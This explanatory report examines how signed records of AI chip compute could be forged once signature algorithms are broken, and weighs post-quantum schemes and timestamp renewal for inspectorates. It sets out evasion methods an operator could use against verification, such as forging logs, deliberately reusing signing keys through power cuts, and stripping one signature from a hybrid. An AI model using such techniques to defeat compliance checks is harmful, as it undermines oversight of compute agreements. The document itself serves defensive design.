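Somebody forging a nine-year-old log has more time to break a key than a thief redirecting a payment, who may have only minutes. At a week per key, one machine would need more than 380 years to break the keys of all 20,000 chips in the 2036 case. The forger could instead spend a week breaking the manufacturer's certificate key and then certify 20,000 new chip keys, but saved copies of the genuine certificates would expose the forgery. If breaking a key took only ten minutes, the forger could break all 20,000 original keys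 in under five months, and the saved certificates would not expose the forgery.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the press release, which said that leading AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

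Other official statements were less alarming. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take "a measured approach". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, called the matter urgent and told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Cloudflare and seven other large technology companies called for migration as soon as possible.

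Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, which Otto's article had linked to the NSA's warning. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

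On 7 December, *The New York Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* reports that Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) notes that the affected algorithms and products remain unidentified.

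### Which signatures are in doubt

Engineers had already tried to work out the answer from the NSA's instructions. The agency asks operators to look especially for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger standard curves (the number is the key length in bits). Those other curves include P-256, one of the most common types of key on the web. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He considers RSA and P-384 possible stopgaps.

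*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) describes the strongest clue, which is an inconsistency. NIST rates P-256 as about as secure as 3,072-bit RSA, yet the NSA still tolerates the weaker 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems and makes no such exception for P-256. The reason may be innocent. Some old equipment handles only RSA-2048, while the NSA may know of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384.

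Hurst initially doubted Valsorda's reading because the NSA's earlier guidance had recommended the same larger keys (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026). He changed his mind a day after Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). By Hurst's count, about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key, and Google's own certificate authority accounts for most of them (*Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described a significant advance in "classical cryptanalysis", meaning attacks that run on ordinary computers.

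RSA may be safer than Prince's warning implies. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin argues that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests the AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

For device signatures, the cost of an attack matters as much as the algorithm. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys in websites' own certificates, though it rejects 1,024-bit RSA keys there. Garrett takes this as a hint that P-256 remains the harder of the two to break, but says the range of possible costs is enormous. An attack costing $10 million per key would be a much greater threat to a chipmaker's certificate key than to the key in a single power meter.

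Nobody outside the companies and governments concerned can say when the danger began, either. An inspectorate deciding whether P-256 signatures from 2025 are old enough to trust could take October 2026 as the starting date, but somebody else may have found the weakness earlier, and the inspectorate could only guess when.

Chrome will reject every certificate under a P-256 authority, whatever its date, because a website can get a new one. A verifier of compute records could not simply do the same, because a meter scrapped in 2030 can't sign its 2027 readings again.

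### The deadlines

| Who | What has to change | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Certificate authorities trusted by Chrome | No more P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems; critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
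| IBM | Wider use of post-quantum signatures | 2028–2029 |
| US federal agencies | The whole transition | 2030, previously 2035 |

The January date comes from the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), and the 2030 date comes from an executive order of June 2026. The companies' dates are targets they set themselves.

Some of these dates will be hard to meet. The NSA's advisory sets out six steps, from listing the algorithms in use to replacing certificates and updating firmware. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) estimates that the work will take months to years, partly because an agency must build a new signing authority before it can issue new certificates. Only 16 post-quantum products had the necessary federal security certification in September 2026. The institute finds the NSA's tone "slightly alarmist" and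 warns that trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

All these deadlines concern the algorithms systems will use in future. An operator could meet every one and still have a 2027 training log protected only by a P-256 signature.

### Forging later and decrypting later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, a spy copies encrypted messages today and waits for a way to read them. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The owner cannot protect the copies afterwards, because re-encrypting the originals does not change them.

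In a forge-later attack, somebody waits until a signature algorithm can be broken, then uses it to sign a false record that appears to be old. The forger needs only a public key in advance, and this is usually in a certificate. In 2035, the operator in the 2036 case could calculate chip 204417's private key from its public key, write a log for July 2027 that shows the chip as idle, and sign it with a mathematically valid signature.

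An honest record-keeper, unlike the owner of a stolen message, can still protect a record after it exists. A forged log will not match a hash of the genuine log that the inspectorate holds or that both sides published before the signature scheme was broken. A log signed with P-256 in 2027 could be protected this way in 2028 or 2029, as long as nobody could yet forge the signature.

| | Decrypt later | Forge later |
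|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs from today | A copy of the encrypted data | A public key |
| What the attacker gains | The secrets in old messages | False records that look old |
| Can the owner still prevent it after 2027? | No, if the attacker has a copy | Yes, by anchoring a hash before the break |
| What happens if the owner acts too late | Every copied message becomes readable | Genuine and forged records look alike |

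A guilty operator could disown its genuine 2027 declaration as a forgery once anyone can calculate its private key, without having to leak the key first. An inspectorate that had only the signature could not disprove the claim.

Compute agreements face both attacks. If an operator sends model weights between two data centres in 2027 over a link that relies on elliptic curves, a rival state that records the traffic may be able to read the weights years later with a quantum computer. The encrypted drives in the operator's vault are safer, because drive encryption normally uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, and Shor's algorithm does not apply to that kind of encryption.

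### The keys inside present AI chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, signs its attestations with ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve method, on the P-384 curve. The factory burns each chip's private identity key into fuses, tiny links that can be set only once. The H100's confidential computing also relies on a main processor with its own protections, usually from AMD or Intel. AMD also uses P-384, but Intel uses P-256. Many servers also contain a trusted platform module, and Garrett writes that most modules more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

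| Device | Attestation signature | What the owner can replace in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | ECDSA P-384 | Firmware, but not the identity key in the fuses |
| AMD server processors | ECDSA P-384, under RSA-4096 certificates | A firmware update produces a new key of the same type from a fixed secret |
| Intel server processors | ECDSA P-256 | The same, with a new certificate |
| Older trusted platform modules | RSA-2048 or ECDSA P-256 | Keys, but only of the types that the module supports |

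If Valsorda is right, the AI chip's signature is secure for now, but on an Intel server the processor's signature that accompanies it may not be. An attacker who could forge the processor's signature might claim that an approved program had been giving the AI chip its work when a different one had. Using P-384 would not help for long against a quantum computer. The best long-known attack on ordinary computers takes 2^64 times as many steps for P-384 as for P-256, but Shor's algorithm takes only about three and a half times as many. Hurst recalls that Google's certificate authority chose P-256 partly because experts expected both curves to be broken at around the same time.

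A firmware update could in principle give a chip a second, post-quantum key, which the chip could sign with its old key to show that the new one is genuine. This has to happen before the old key is broken, because afterwards a forger could use it to sign a false key. The chip also has to check that the update comes from its manufacturer, using another public key that is often fixed in the hardware. If that key is broken too, an operator could install firmware that signs false logs. Newer designs avoid some of these problems. Caliptra, an open-source security block whose founders include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, has supported a post-quantum signature since its second version.

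### Are signatures less urgent than encryption?

Engineers moving to post-quantum cryptography have usually replaced encryption first, because a message recorded today may still be worth reading when an attacker becomes able to decrypt it. A browser checks a bank's signature when it connects, so an attacker who learns to forge that signature in 2035 cannot interfere with a connection made in 2027. Valsorda still puts encryption first, but he writes that post-quantum authentication has gone from "a later thing to a now thing". Replacing authentication also takes longer, because a system stays vulnerable for as long as it accepts even one old root key.

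Compute records are not always checked as soon as they are signed, whereas the usual argument assumes that people check signatures immediately. An inspector may first examine a 2027 attestation in 2036. The inspectorate could still protect the attestation without waiting for new chips, since doing so requires only a hash and a reliable date.

Hashes cannot protect records that a chip signs after forgery becomes possible. Suppose that an operator buys chips with fixed P-384 keys in 2026 and runs them until 2034, and that forgery becomes possible in 2031. The inspectorate can protect the records made in the first five years. In the last three, the operator could forge an attestation and submit it the same day with a genuine timestamp. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought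 today may be impossible to secure later.

Garrett gives a reason not to rush to replace such hardware. He guesses that physically extracting a key from a trusted platform module costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the algorithm is not the weakest part of the device. An operator under suspicion has the chips in its own building, so it may already be able to extract the keys physically.

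But physical extraction requires the chip, and the operator in the 2036 case scrapped its chips long ago. If inspectors watched the shredding, nobody can extract the keys any more. A mathematical attack requires only the public keys, which the inspectorate has to keep to check the old signatures. For records from destroyed chips, the inspectorate should therefore secure the hashes first. For chips that will still be running in the 2030s, it should require at purchase either a replaceable post-quantum key or a separate device beside the chip that can sign with one.

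## Which signature schemes suit records that must last?

An inspector may not check a record from 2027 until the 2040s, so a chip's post-quantum signatures must resist attacks that use decades of new mathematics as well as quantum computers. The main options fall into two families. ML-DSA and FN-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, as do LMS and XMSS, which are very similar to each other.

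The table gives the sizes at high security levels, mostly from Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, an IETF guide.

| Scheme | What it relies on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | US standard in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, for comparison | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 | Final, but due for replacement |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | Final since 2024 |
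| FN-DSA-1024 | Structured lattices | 1,793 | 1,280 | In preparation |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Hash functions | 64 | 29,792 | Final since 2024; smaller versions in draft |
| LMS, for up to 33 million signatures | Hash functions | 56 | 1,932 | Final since 2020 |

ML-DSA is generally the fastest at signing, while FN-DSA signatures can be faster to check. SLH-DSA is slower at both. According to NIST, signing with SLH-DSA-128s, the scheme's most compact standard version, requires 2.2 million hash calculations and takes about 0.2 seconds on a server processor.

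FN-DSA's small signatures look attractive for a cluster that signs constantly, but the scheme is hard to implement safely. It needs floating-point arithmetic, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that the key can leak through measurements of the device unless every operation takes the same time. An operator under suspicion could take such measurements for years. The standard is also late. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described NIST's draft as "basically written, awaiting approval" in September 2025, but NIST had still not published it about a year later, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*.

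### Equations with small errors

ML-DSA hides its private key in a set of equations that are slightly wrong. If two secret numbers are *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, anyone who knows that 2*x* + 7*y* = 41 and 4*x* + *y* = 17 can find them with school algebra. If the published results are 42 and 16 instead, the algebra gives 2.7 and 5.2, and rounding still reveals the secret. But ML-DSA has at least a thousand unknowns and publishes only remainders after division by 8,380,417. Each step of the algebra multiplies the errors, which soon become too large for rounding to remove. Finding the secret then amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in so many dimensions.

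A table of random coefficients for a thousand unknowns would make the public key enormous, so ML-DSA arranges the coefficients in square blocks and makes only the first row of each block random. Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. In a block four numbers wide, the row 2, 7, 1, 8 is followed by −8, 2, 7, 1. The width of a block, called the degree, is 256 in ML-DSA, so 256 numbers describe all 65,536 in the block.

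This regularity makes a lattice "structured", and it might also help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks don't use it. In 2026, AI models began to find ways to use it.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The first warning concerned HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering adding to its standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened it. The model found an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which let an attacker search for the key in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which, according to The Hacker News (2026), was the only lattice-based one among the nine remaining candidates.

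In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) sees the discovery as evidence that the evaluation process works. That is fair for HAWK, since reviewers caught the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. But if someone found a similar flaw in ML-DSA in 2034, seven years of compute records might already carry ML-DSA signatures.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses, two weeks after sharing drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its assessment the same day.

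The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which describes how its cost grows with the degree. If *n* is the degree, the cost of an exponential attack grows roughly like 2^*n*, and that of a quasi-polynomial one like *n*^(log *n*), with logarithms to base 2. Leaving out all constants, the growth looks like this:

| Degree | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 256^8 = 2^64 |
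| 512 | 2^512 | 512^9 = 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 1,024^10 = 2^100 |

Doubling the degree squares the work required for the exponential attack, but the first doubling multiplies the work required for the quasi-polynomial attack by only about 131,000.

The constants determine whether the attack is practical at the sizes people use. If the exponent in the last column were 20 times larger, for example, the attack at degree 256 would take 2^1,280 steps. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would actually take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. NIST's target for that version is roughly the difficulty of finding a SHA-256 collision, or about 2^128 attempts on ordinary computers. A forger would therefore do better with the older attacks, but those are infeasible too.

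ML-DSA's stronger versions add more blocks and keep the degree at 256, and the new attack does not exploit added blocks in the same way as a higher degree. FN-DSA doubles its degree from 512 to 1,024 to reach its higher security level, so in theory the larger version gains less protection against a quantum computer than its designers expected.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three of the company's papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. But Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in ML-DSA over the long run. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether such improvements will ever threaten the standards.

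Some such results turn out to be wrong. In August, the computer scientist Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm that he claimed could solve lattice problems far faster than known algorithms. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers soon proved that it could not work.

### What the reviewers advise

CIRG advises organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older schemes would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which for ML-DSA means ML-DSA-87. It also encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

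NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards. Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advises organizations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hurried key change is more likely to cause harm than the attack is.

Ryan's advice suits a company that can change its keys when the guidance changes. An inspectorate setting the rules for 2027 has more reason to be cautious, because it will have to keep relying on the signatures it collects. It can also choose a scheme that does not use lattices.

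### Signing with nothing but a hash function

The simplest hash-based signature works for only one message. For example, a meter might sign readings that have four-bit hashes. For each of the four bits, the meter creates two secret random numbers, one for a 0 and one for a 1, and publishes the hashes of all eight as its public key. To sign a reading with the hash 0110, it reveals the secret number that matches each bit. An inspector hashes the four numbers and compares the results with the public key. To sign a reading with the hash 1110 instead, a forger would need the other secret number for the first bit, and would have to reverse the hash function to get it.

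LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this method and put many one-time keys under a Merkle tree, whose root is the public key. Each signature includes the path from its one-time key to the root. The signer has to keep a record, called its state, of which keys it has used.

Signing twice with the same key makes forgery easier. If the toy meter signs 0110 and then 0011 with one key, it reveals both secret numbers for the second and fourth places, so anyone can sign 0010 and 0111, which the meter never signed. With 256-bit hashes, the hashes of two random messages agree in about 128 places, so a forger would still need about 2^128 attempts to find a false reading whose hash matches in those places. After four messages, the hashes all agree in only about 32 places, and 2^32 attempts take a computer minutes at most. The compact version used in LMS and XMSS weakens faster, and a single reuse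 can be enough for a practical forgery.

A signing key can be reused by accident, such as when a technician restores a server from last week's backup. In a compute agreement, the operator could also cause reuse on purpose, because it controls the electricity supply to the inspectorate's meter. If the meter signs a reading before saving its new state, a power cut at the right moment will make it use the same key again. A careful designer would have the meter save its state first, even though this occasionally wastes a key.

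An operator might also reuse one of its own keys deliberately, so that it can later disown a declaration as a forgery. LMS makes reuse easy to detect, because each signature contains the number of its one-time key. The inspectorate can reject any signature whose key number it has seen before and hold the operator responsible. The numbers also work as a counter, though a missing number may mean only that the device skipped a key.

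SLH-DSA is stateless, meaning the signer does not have to track which keys it has used. It has so many keys that the signer can pick one at random each time, and the keys that sign messages remain secure if they are reused a few times. A single SLH-DSA key can sign 2^64 messages. However, its signatures are long because each must include several smaller signatures that link the chosen key to the root.

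In the NIST draft *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases*, Moody and Dang (2026) propose shorter signatures for keys that sign no more than 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times. A key that signs once a minute would reach that limit in 32 years. The smallest signatures would be 3,856 bytes, and those with the highest security would be 14,944 bytes. In *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets*, Fluhrer (2026) counts about 1.46 billion hash calculations to make one of the smallest signatures. At the speed NIST measured for SLH-DSA-128s, that would take more than two minutes, too long for a server that signs once a minute. Fluhrer shows that storing a few kilobytes of intermediate hashes would cut the time to about 28 seconds.

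### Is the extra size worth it?

A record signed with ML-DSA depends on both the lattice problem and a hash function, while one signed with SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function. Compute records need a secure hash function anyway, since Merkle trees, commitments and the checks on copied files all use one. If SHA-256 failed, much of the evidence would be unreliable whichever signature scheme the operator had chosen. SLH-DSA therefore adds almost no new way for the evidence to fail, while ML-DSA adds a dependence on the lattice problem, which researchers weakened, at least in theory, in November 2026.

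To get the full benefit, the log and the signatures should use the same family of hash functions. SLH-DSA can be built on either SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or SHAKE. A log that combined a SHA-256 tree with SHAKE signatures would depend on the security of both functions.

An AI model may yet weaken a hash function too. Anthropic's July post also reported a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most common encryption method. But a collision alone does not break SLH-DSA, because it mixes a value that an attacker cannot know beforehand into each message's hash. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this protection disappears if the signer hashes the message separately first. A log server does this when it signs a Merkle root, so if two different logs were prepared with the same root, a signature on that root would be valid for both, however strong the signature scheme.

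The main drawbacks of SLH-DSA are its large signatures and slow signing, and their importance depends on who signs and how often. If each of 100,000 chips signs once a minute for ten years, they produce about 526 billion signatures. The site can instead collect each minute's entries from all its chips in a Merkle tree and sign only the root.

| Who signs | Signatures in ten years | Total with ML-DSA-87 | Total with SLH-DSA-256s |
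|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip, every minute | 526 billion | 2.4 petabytes | 15.7 petabytes |
| Each chip, once a day | 365 million | 1.7 terabytes | 10.9 terabytes |
| The site, every minute | 5.3 million | 24 gigabytes | 157 gigabytes |

For a site's roots, the difference between 24 and 157 gigabytes is trivial, since both fit on one cheap drive. SLH-DSA is the better choice there. An LMS key with room for 33 million signatures would need only about 10 gigabytes, but the operator would have to look after its state for ten years. (The next smaller size has room for about a million signatures and would run out in two years.)

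Storing even the petabytes in the first row would cost little compared with a data centre that costs billions. At the drive price that Cankaya and colleagues used to estimate the cost of storing network traffic, 2.4 petabytes would cost about €43,000 and 15.7 petabytes about €280,000. Signing is the harder problem. A small security processor inside an AI chip is much slower than a server, and signing with SLH-DSA could keep it busy for much of each minute, so ML-DSA is more practical for the chips.

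### What is lost when chips do not sign

Signing only the site's root requires far fewer signatures than having each chip sign its own entries, but it proves only that the site included an entry in its tree. A chip's signature would show that the entry came from that chip, or from someone who had its key. If only the site signed the log for July 2027, and the log records chip 204417 as idle, the inspectorate has to rely on the operator's claim that it was.

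The server that builds the tree could also change an entry before hashing it. Theft of the site's key does more damage too, since that key covers the records of all 100,000 chips.

A daily signature from each chip would restore most of the protection. The chip could send an unsigned entry every minute, link the entries in a hash chain and sign the end of the chain at midnight, so the server could not alter an entry without being detected. The site would put the daily signatures in its own hash tree and sign the root with SLH-DSA. If ML-DSA were broken in 2034, that root would still show which chip signatures had existed in 2027.

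Under the daily scheme, a chip that breaks down can leave up to 24 hours of its entries without its signature. A dishonest operator could invent breakdowns to exploit this, but to hide the forbidden run in the 2036 case it would have to report about 2.9 million of them in a year, or roughly 144 per chip.

The IETF's *SLH-DSA-MTL-DNSSEC* (2026) proposes a similar saving for the internet's domain name system. It describes long, full signatures and condensed ones that rely on a full signature the checker already has.

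### Two signatures on one record

A hybrid signature combines two schemes, and a checker accepts the record only if both signatures are valid, so an attacker has to break both schemes to forge it. Banerjee and colleagues recommend pairing a post-quantum scheme with an older one as the simplest option during the transition. Adding an elliptic-curve signature on P-384 to an ML-DSA-87 signature makes it 96 bytes longer, or about 2%. The elliptic-curve signature would protect the record if someone broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before a large quantum computer existed.

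That protection may be short-lived, and it is even less useful if the recent AI discoveries have weakened elliptic curves. Pairing ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s would give longer-lasting protection. Signing once a minute with both schemes would produce about 181 gigabytes of signatures in ten years. Both schemes use hash functions, so some hashing failures would break both, but the pair would guard against a programming error in either implementation. Such errors are likely at first, because the software and hardware for post-quantum signatures are new.

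Hybrids could also help rival states agree on a standard. China and Russia have their own national cryptography standards, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that one combined operation could satisfy the rules of both sides. If a log head were signed with both an American and a Chinese scheme, each government could rely on the signature it trusts, even if it suspected a hidden weakness in the other's algorithm.

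In a stripping attack on a hybrid signature, the attacker removes one of the record's two signatures and presents the record as if it had only ever needed the other. This works if the remaining signature's key is also valid on its own, so engineers should create new keys for each hybrid and never reuse an old one.

The problem is worse for old records. By 2036, an inspector may not know whether a meter was supposed to use one signature or two in 2027. A forger who could break P-384 but not ML-DSA might produce a reading with only the P-384 signature and claim that the meter had not yet received its update. The inspectorate should therefore keep a dated list of the signatures it required from each device.

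### Support in chips and protocols in late 2026

A chip's identity key usually sits in a root of trust, a small security block that the rest of the chip depends on. Version 2.0 of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, can use ML-DSA for the chip's identity and for signing measurements of the software it has started, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project. Version 2.1 adds post-quantum encryption.

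The circuits need little space. According to CHIPS Alliance, those for ML-DSA-87 and the encryption together occupy about 0.11 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre chip. That is about one part in 7,000 of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100 (814 square millimetres). Keeping the key secret is more difficult. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked Caliptra's ML-DSA circuits by measuring their power consumption. Caliptra 2.1 includes countermeasures against such attacks.

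A chip also needs a protocol that can carry the longer signatures. Servers commonly request attestations from their components through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 1.4 in 2025. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the specification for trusted platform modules, has added ML-DSA to it. Neither change upgrades equipment already in a data centre. A new chip may contain a suitable hardware block but still sign its attestations with an elliptic curve, so a buyer has to ask which algorithm it uses.

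The buyer should also ask how the manufacturer signs the chip's certificate. If the manufacturer certified an ML-DSA key with ECDSA, a forger has to break only the manufacturer's ECDSA key. The large size of SLH-DSA signatures hardly matters here, because each chip needs only one certificate. For 100,000 chips, the signatures would total about 3 gigabytes.

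## How can old records stay provable after an algorithm fails?

Even if a buyer vets a chip's signatures carefully in 2027, someone could break the signature algorithm in 2033. The old records will remain good evidence if someone has renewed them, which means protecting them with a newer algorithm while the old one still works.

Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann (2016), in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*, describe the simplest version. A timestamp authority signs the data *d* together with the date *t*₀. Before that signature weakens, an authority signs the data again, along with the first date, the first signature and the new date:

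- First timestamp: *s*₀ = Sign(*d*, *t*₀)
- First renewal: *s*₁ = Sign(*d*, *t*₀, *s*₀, *t*₁)
- Second renewal: *s*₂ = Sign(*d*, *t*₀, *s*₀, *t*₁, *s*₁, *t*₂)

A checker can rely on the date *t*₀ if each signature was still secure when the next one was made and the last is secure today.

Geihs and colleagues proved that nobody can forge such a chain, even with unlimited time, ever faster computers and eventually a quantum computer. Their proof assumes that the authorities sign the correct time and that somebody replaces every algorithm before it fails, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that fails without warning.

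### Two kinds of renewal

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007; RFC 4998) sets out a standard format for this evidence, intended for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. An archive hashes its files into a Merkle tree and gets one timestamp for the root. For each file, it stores the timestamp and an inclusion proof. It can later delete one file without weakening the evidence for the others.

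If only the timestamp's signature is weakening, or its certificate is about to expire, the archive uses timestamp renewal. It hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for that hash, without opening the files. One new timestamp can cover any number of old ones. An operator that has its log head timestamped every minute for nine years collects about 4.7 million timestamps, and the archive can put them all in a hash tree and renew them with a single request.

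If the hash function is weakening, the archive needs hash-tree renewal:

1. It chooses a stronger hash function.
2. It hashes every file that still exists with the new function.
3. It hashes all the earlier timestamps for each file, along with their inclusion proofs.
4. It combines the two results into one hash per file.
5. It puts the combined hashes in a new tree and gets a timestamp for the root.

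The third step preserves the original date. Without it, a renewal in 2039 would prove only that the file existed in 2039.

After either kind of renewal, the archive needs to monitor only the newest timestamp and the algorithms behind it. Free software already exists for both kinds, including the Bouncy Castle code library documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. Its hash renewal function takes the data as an input, while timestamp renewal uses the existing timestamps.

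### Why the second kind needs the original data

Hashing the old hash with a stronger function would not work, though it would be much easier than reading every file again. In the toy Merkle tree of compute records, entry 3 had the hash 83. Suppose that in 2039 an archive feeds 83 into a stronger function and has the result, 40917726, timestamped.

In 2045 a forger finds a false entry whose toy hash is also 83. An inspector hashes the false entry and gets 83. The inspector then feeds 83 into the stronger function, gets 40917726 and accepts the forgery. If the archive had fed the entry itself into the stronger function, the genuine entry might have given 61520348 and the false one 07793315, so the forgery would have failed.

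An archive may have some time to rehash its files after the first collisions appear, because collisions alone don't let anyone replace an honest record. That would take a second preimage, a different file with the same hash as the original, and nobody has published a practical way to find one even for MD5. The archive still needs to show that the old hash dates from before the first collisions. Otherwise, the operator may have prepared two files with the same hash in advance, and rehashing would just preserve one of them.

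### If the inspectorate has only commitments

An inspectorate that holds full copies of the records can do both kinds of renewal itself. If it has only hashes, it can renew the timestamps but needs the operator's help to replace the hash function.

The operator would bring each file from its vault into the closed environment that Cankaya proposes for challenges. Computers trusted by each side would check that the file still matched the old hash. They would then calculate the new hash, and only that hash would leave the environment. If the operator had mixed a random number into the original commitment, it would need to have kept the random number too.

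For most small logs, reading the files takes longer than hashing them, but rehashing network traffic takes more work. In the most wasteful case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, a cluster of 100,000 chips generates 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. At 410 gigabits per second, the speed they calculated for hashing circuits on a $4,000 chip, one device would need about 285 days to rehash that traffic. Ten devices could do it in a month if the drives could supply the data fast enough.

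Much of the traffic would no longer exist, because the operator may delete it within days. The inspectorate can't renew a commitment to deleted data, but it can still renew the results it signed when it checked the data, since those are ordinary files. Once the old hash function fails, the inspectorate should reject any file the operator claims to have rediscovered, even if the file matches the hash.

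One precaution is to commit to each file from the start with two hash functions that have different internal designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256. A forger would then have to find one false file that matched both hashes. If each hash covers 150 packets, adding the second would double the verifier's storage for the same cluster from about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes a year.

### One log from 2027 to 2045

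The following timeline for a log from chip 204417 is invented, including the dates on which the algorithms fail.

| Date | Event | What the evidence now depends on |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chip signs its log with a P-384 key. An authority timestamps the log, signature, certificate and revocation list, using SHA-256 and an RSA key | P-384, RSA and SHA-256 |
| 2030 | First renewal: a second authority timestamps the 2027 timestamp, using SHA-256 and an SLH-DSA key | SLH-DSA and SHA-256 |
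| 2033 | A quantum computer breaks P-384 and RSA | No change |
| 2039 | Second renewal: the archive hashes the log and all the earlier evidence with SHA3-512, and a third authority timestamps the result with SLH-DSA | SLH-DSA and SHA3-512 |
| 2042 | Mathematicians find second preimages for SHA-256 | No change |
| 2045 | An inspector checks the log | |

Both SLH-DSA keys use SHAKE, which belongs to the same family as SHA-3, so the failure of SHA-256 doesn't affect their signatures.

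The inspector can reason backwards from the newest timestamp:

- The 2039 timestamp is still secure, so the log and all its earlier evidence existed in 2039.
- SHA-256 and SLH-DSA were secure in 2039, so the 2030 timestamp is genuine, and the 2027 timestamp existed in 2030.
- RSA was secure in 2030, so the 2027 timestamp is genuine too, and the signed log existed in July 2027.
- P-384 was secure in July 2027 and the certificate was valid. The log was therefore signed with chip 204417's key.

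Now suppose nobody carried out the 2030 renewal. From 2033, the operator can calculate the private keys of both the chip and the 2027 authority. In 2034 it writes a log that shows the chip as idle, signs it with the chip's key and adds a timestamp for July 2027. The 2039 renewal preserves this forgery as well as it would a genuine log. In 2045, the inspector can prove that the log existed by 2039, but not that it existed in 2027 or that the chip signed it. The evidence would already have failed at the 2036 inquiry, where an honest operator could not have relied on its genuine log as a defence.

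If the archive instead carried out the 2030 renewal but missed the one in 2039, the timestamps would still prove that somebody had a certain SHA-256 hash stamped in July 2027. But after 2042 a forger could make other logs with the same hash, so nobody could prove which log the timestamps referred to.

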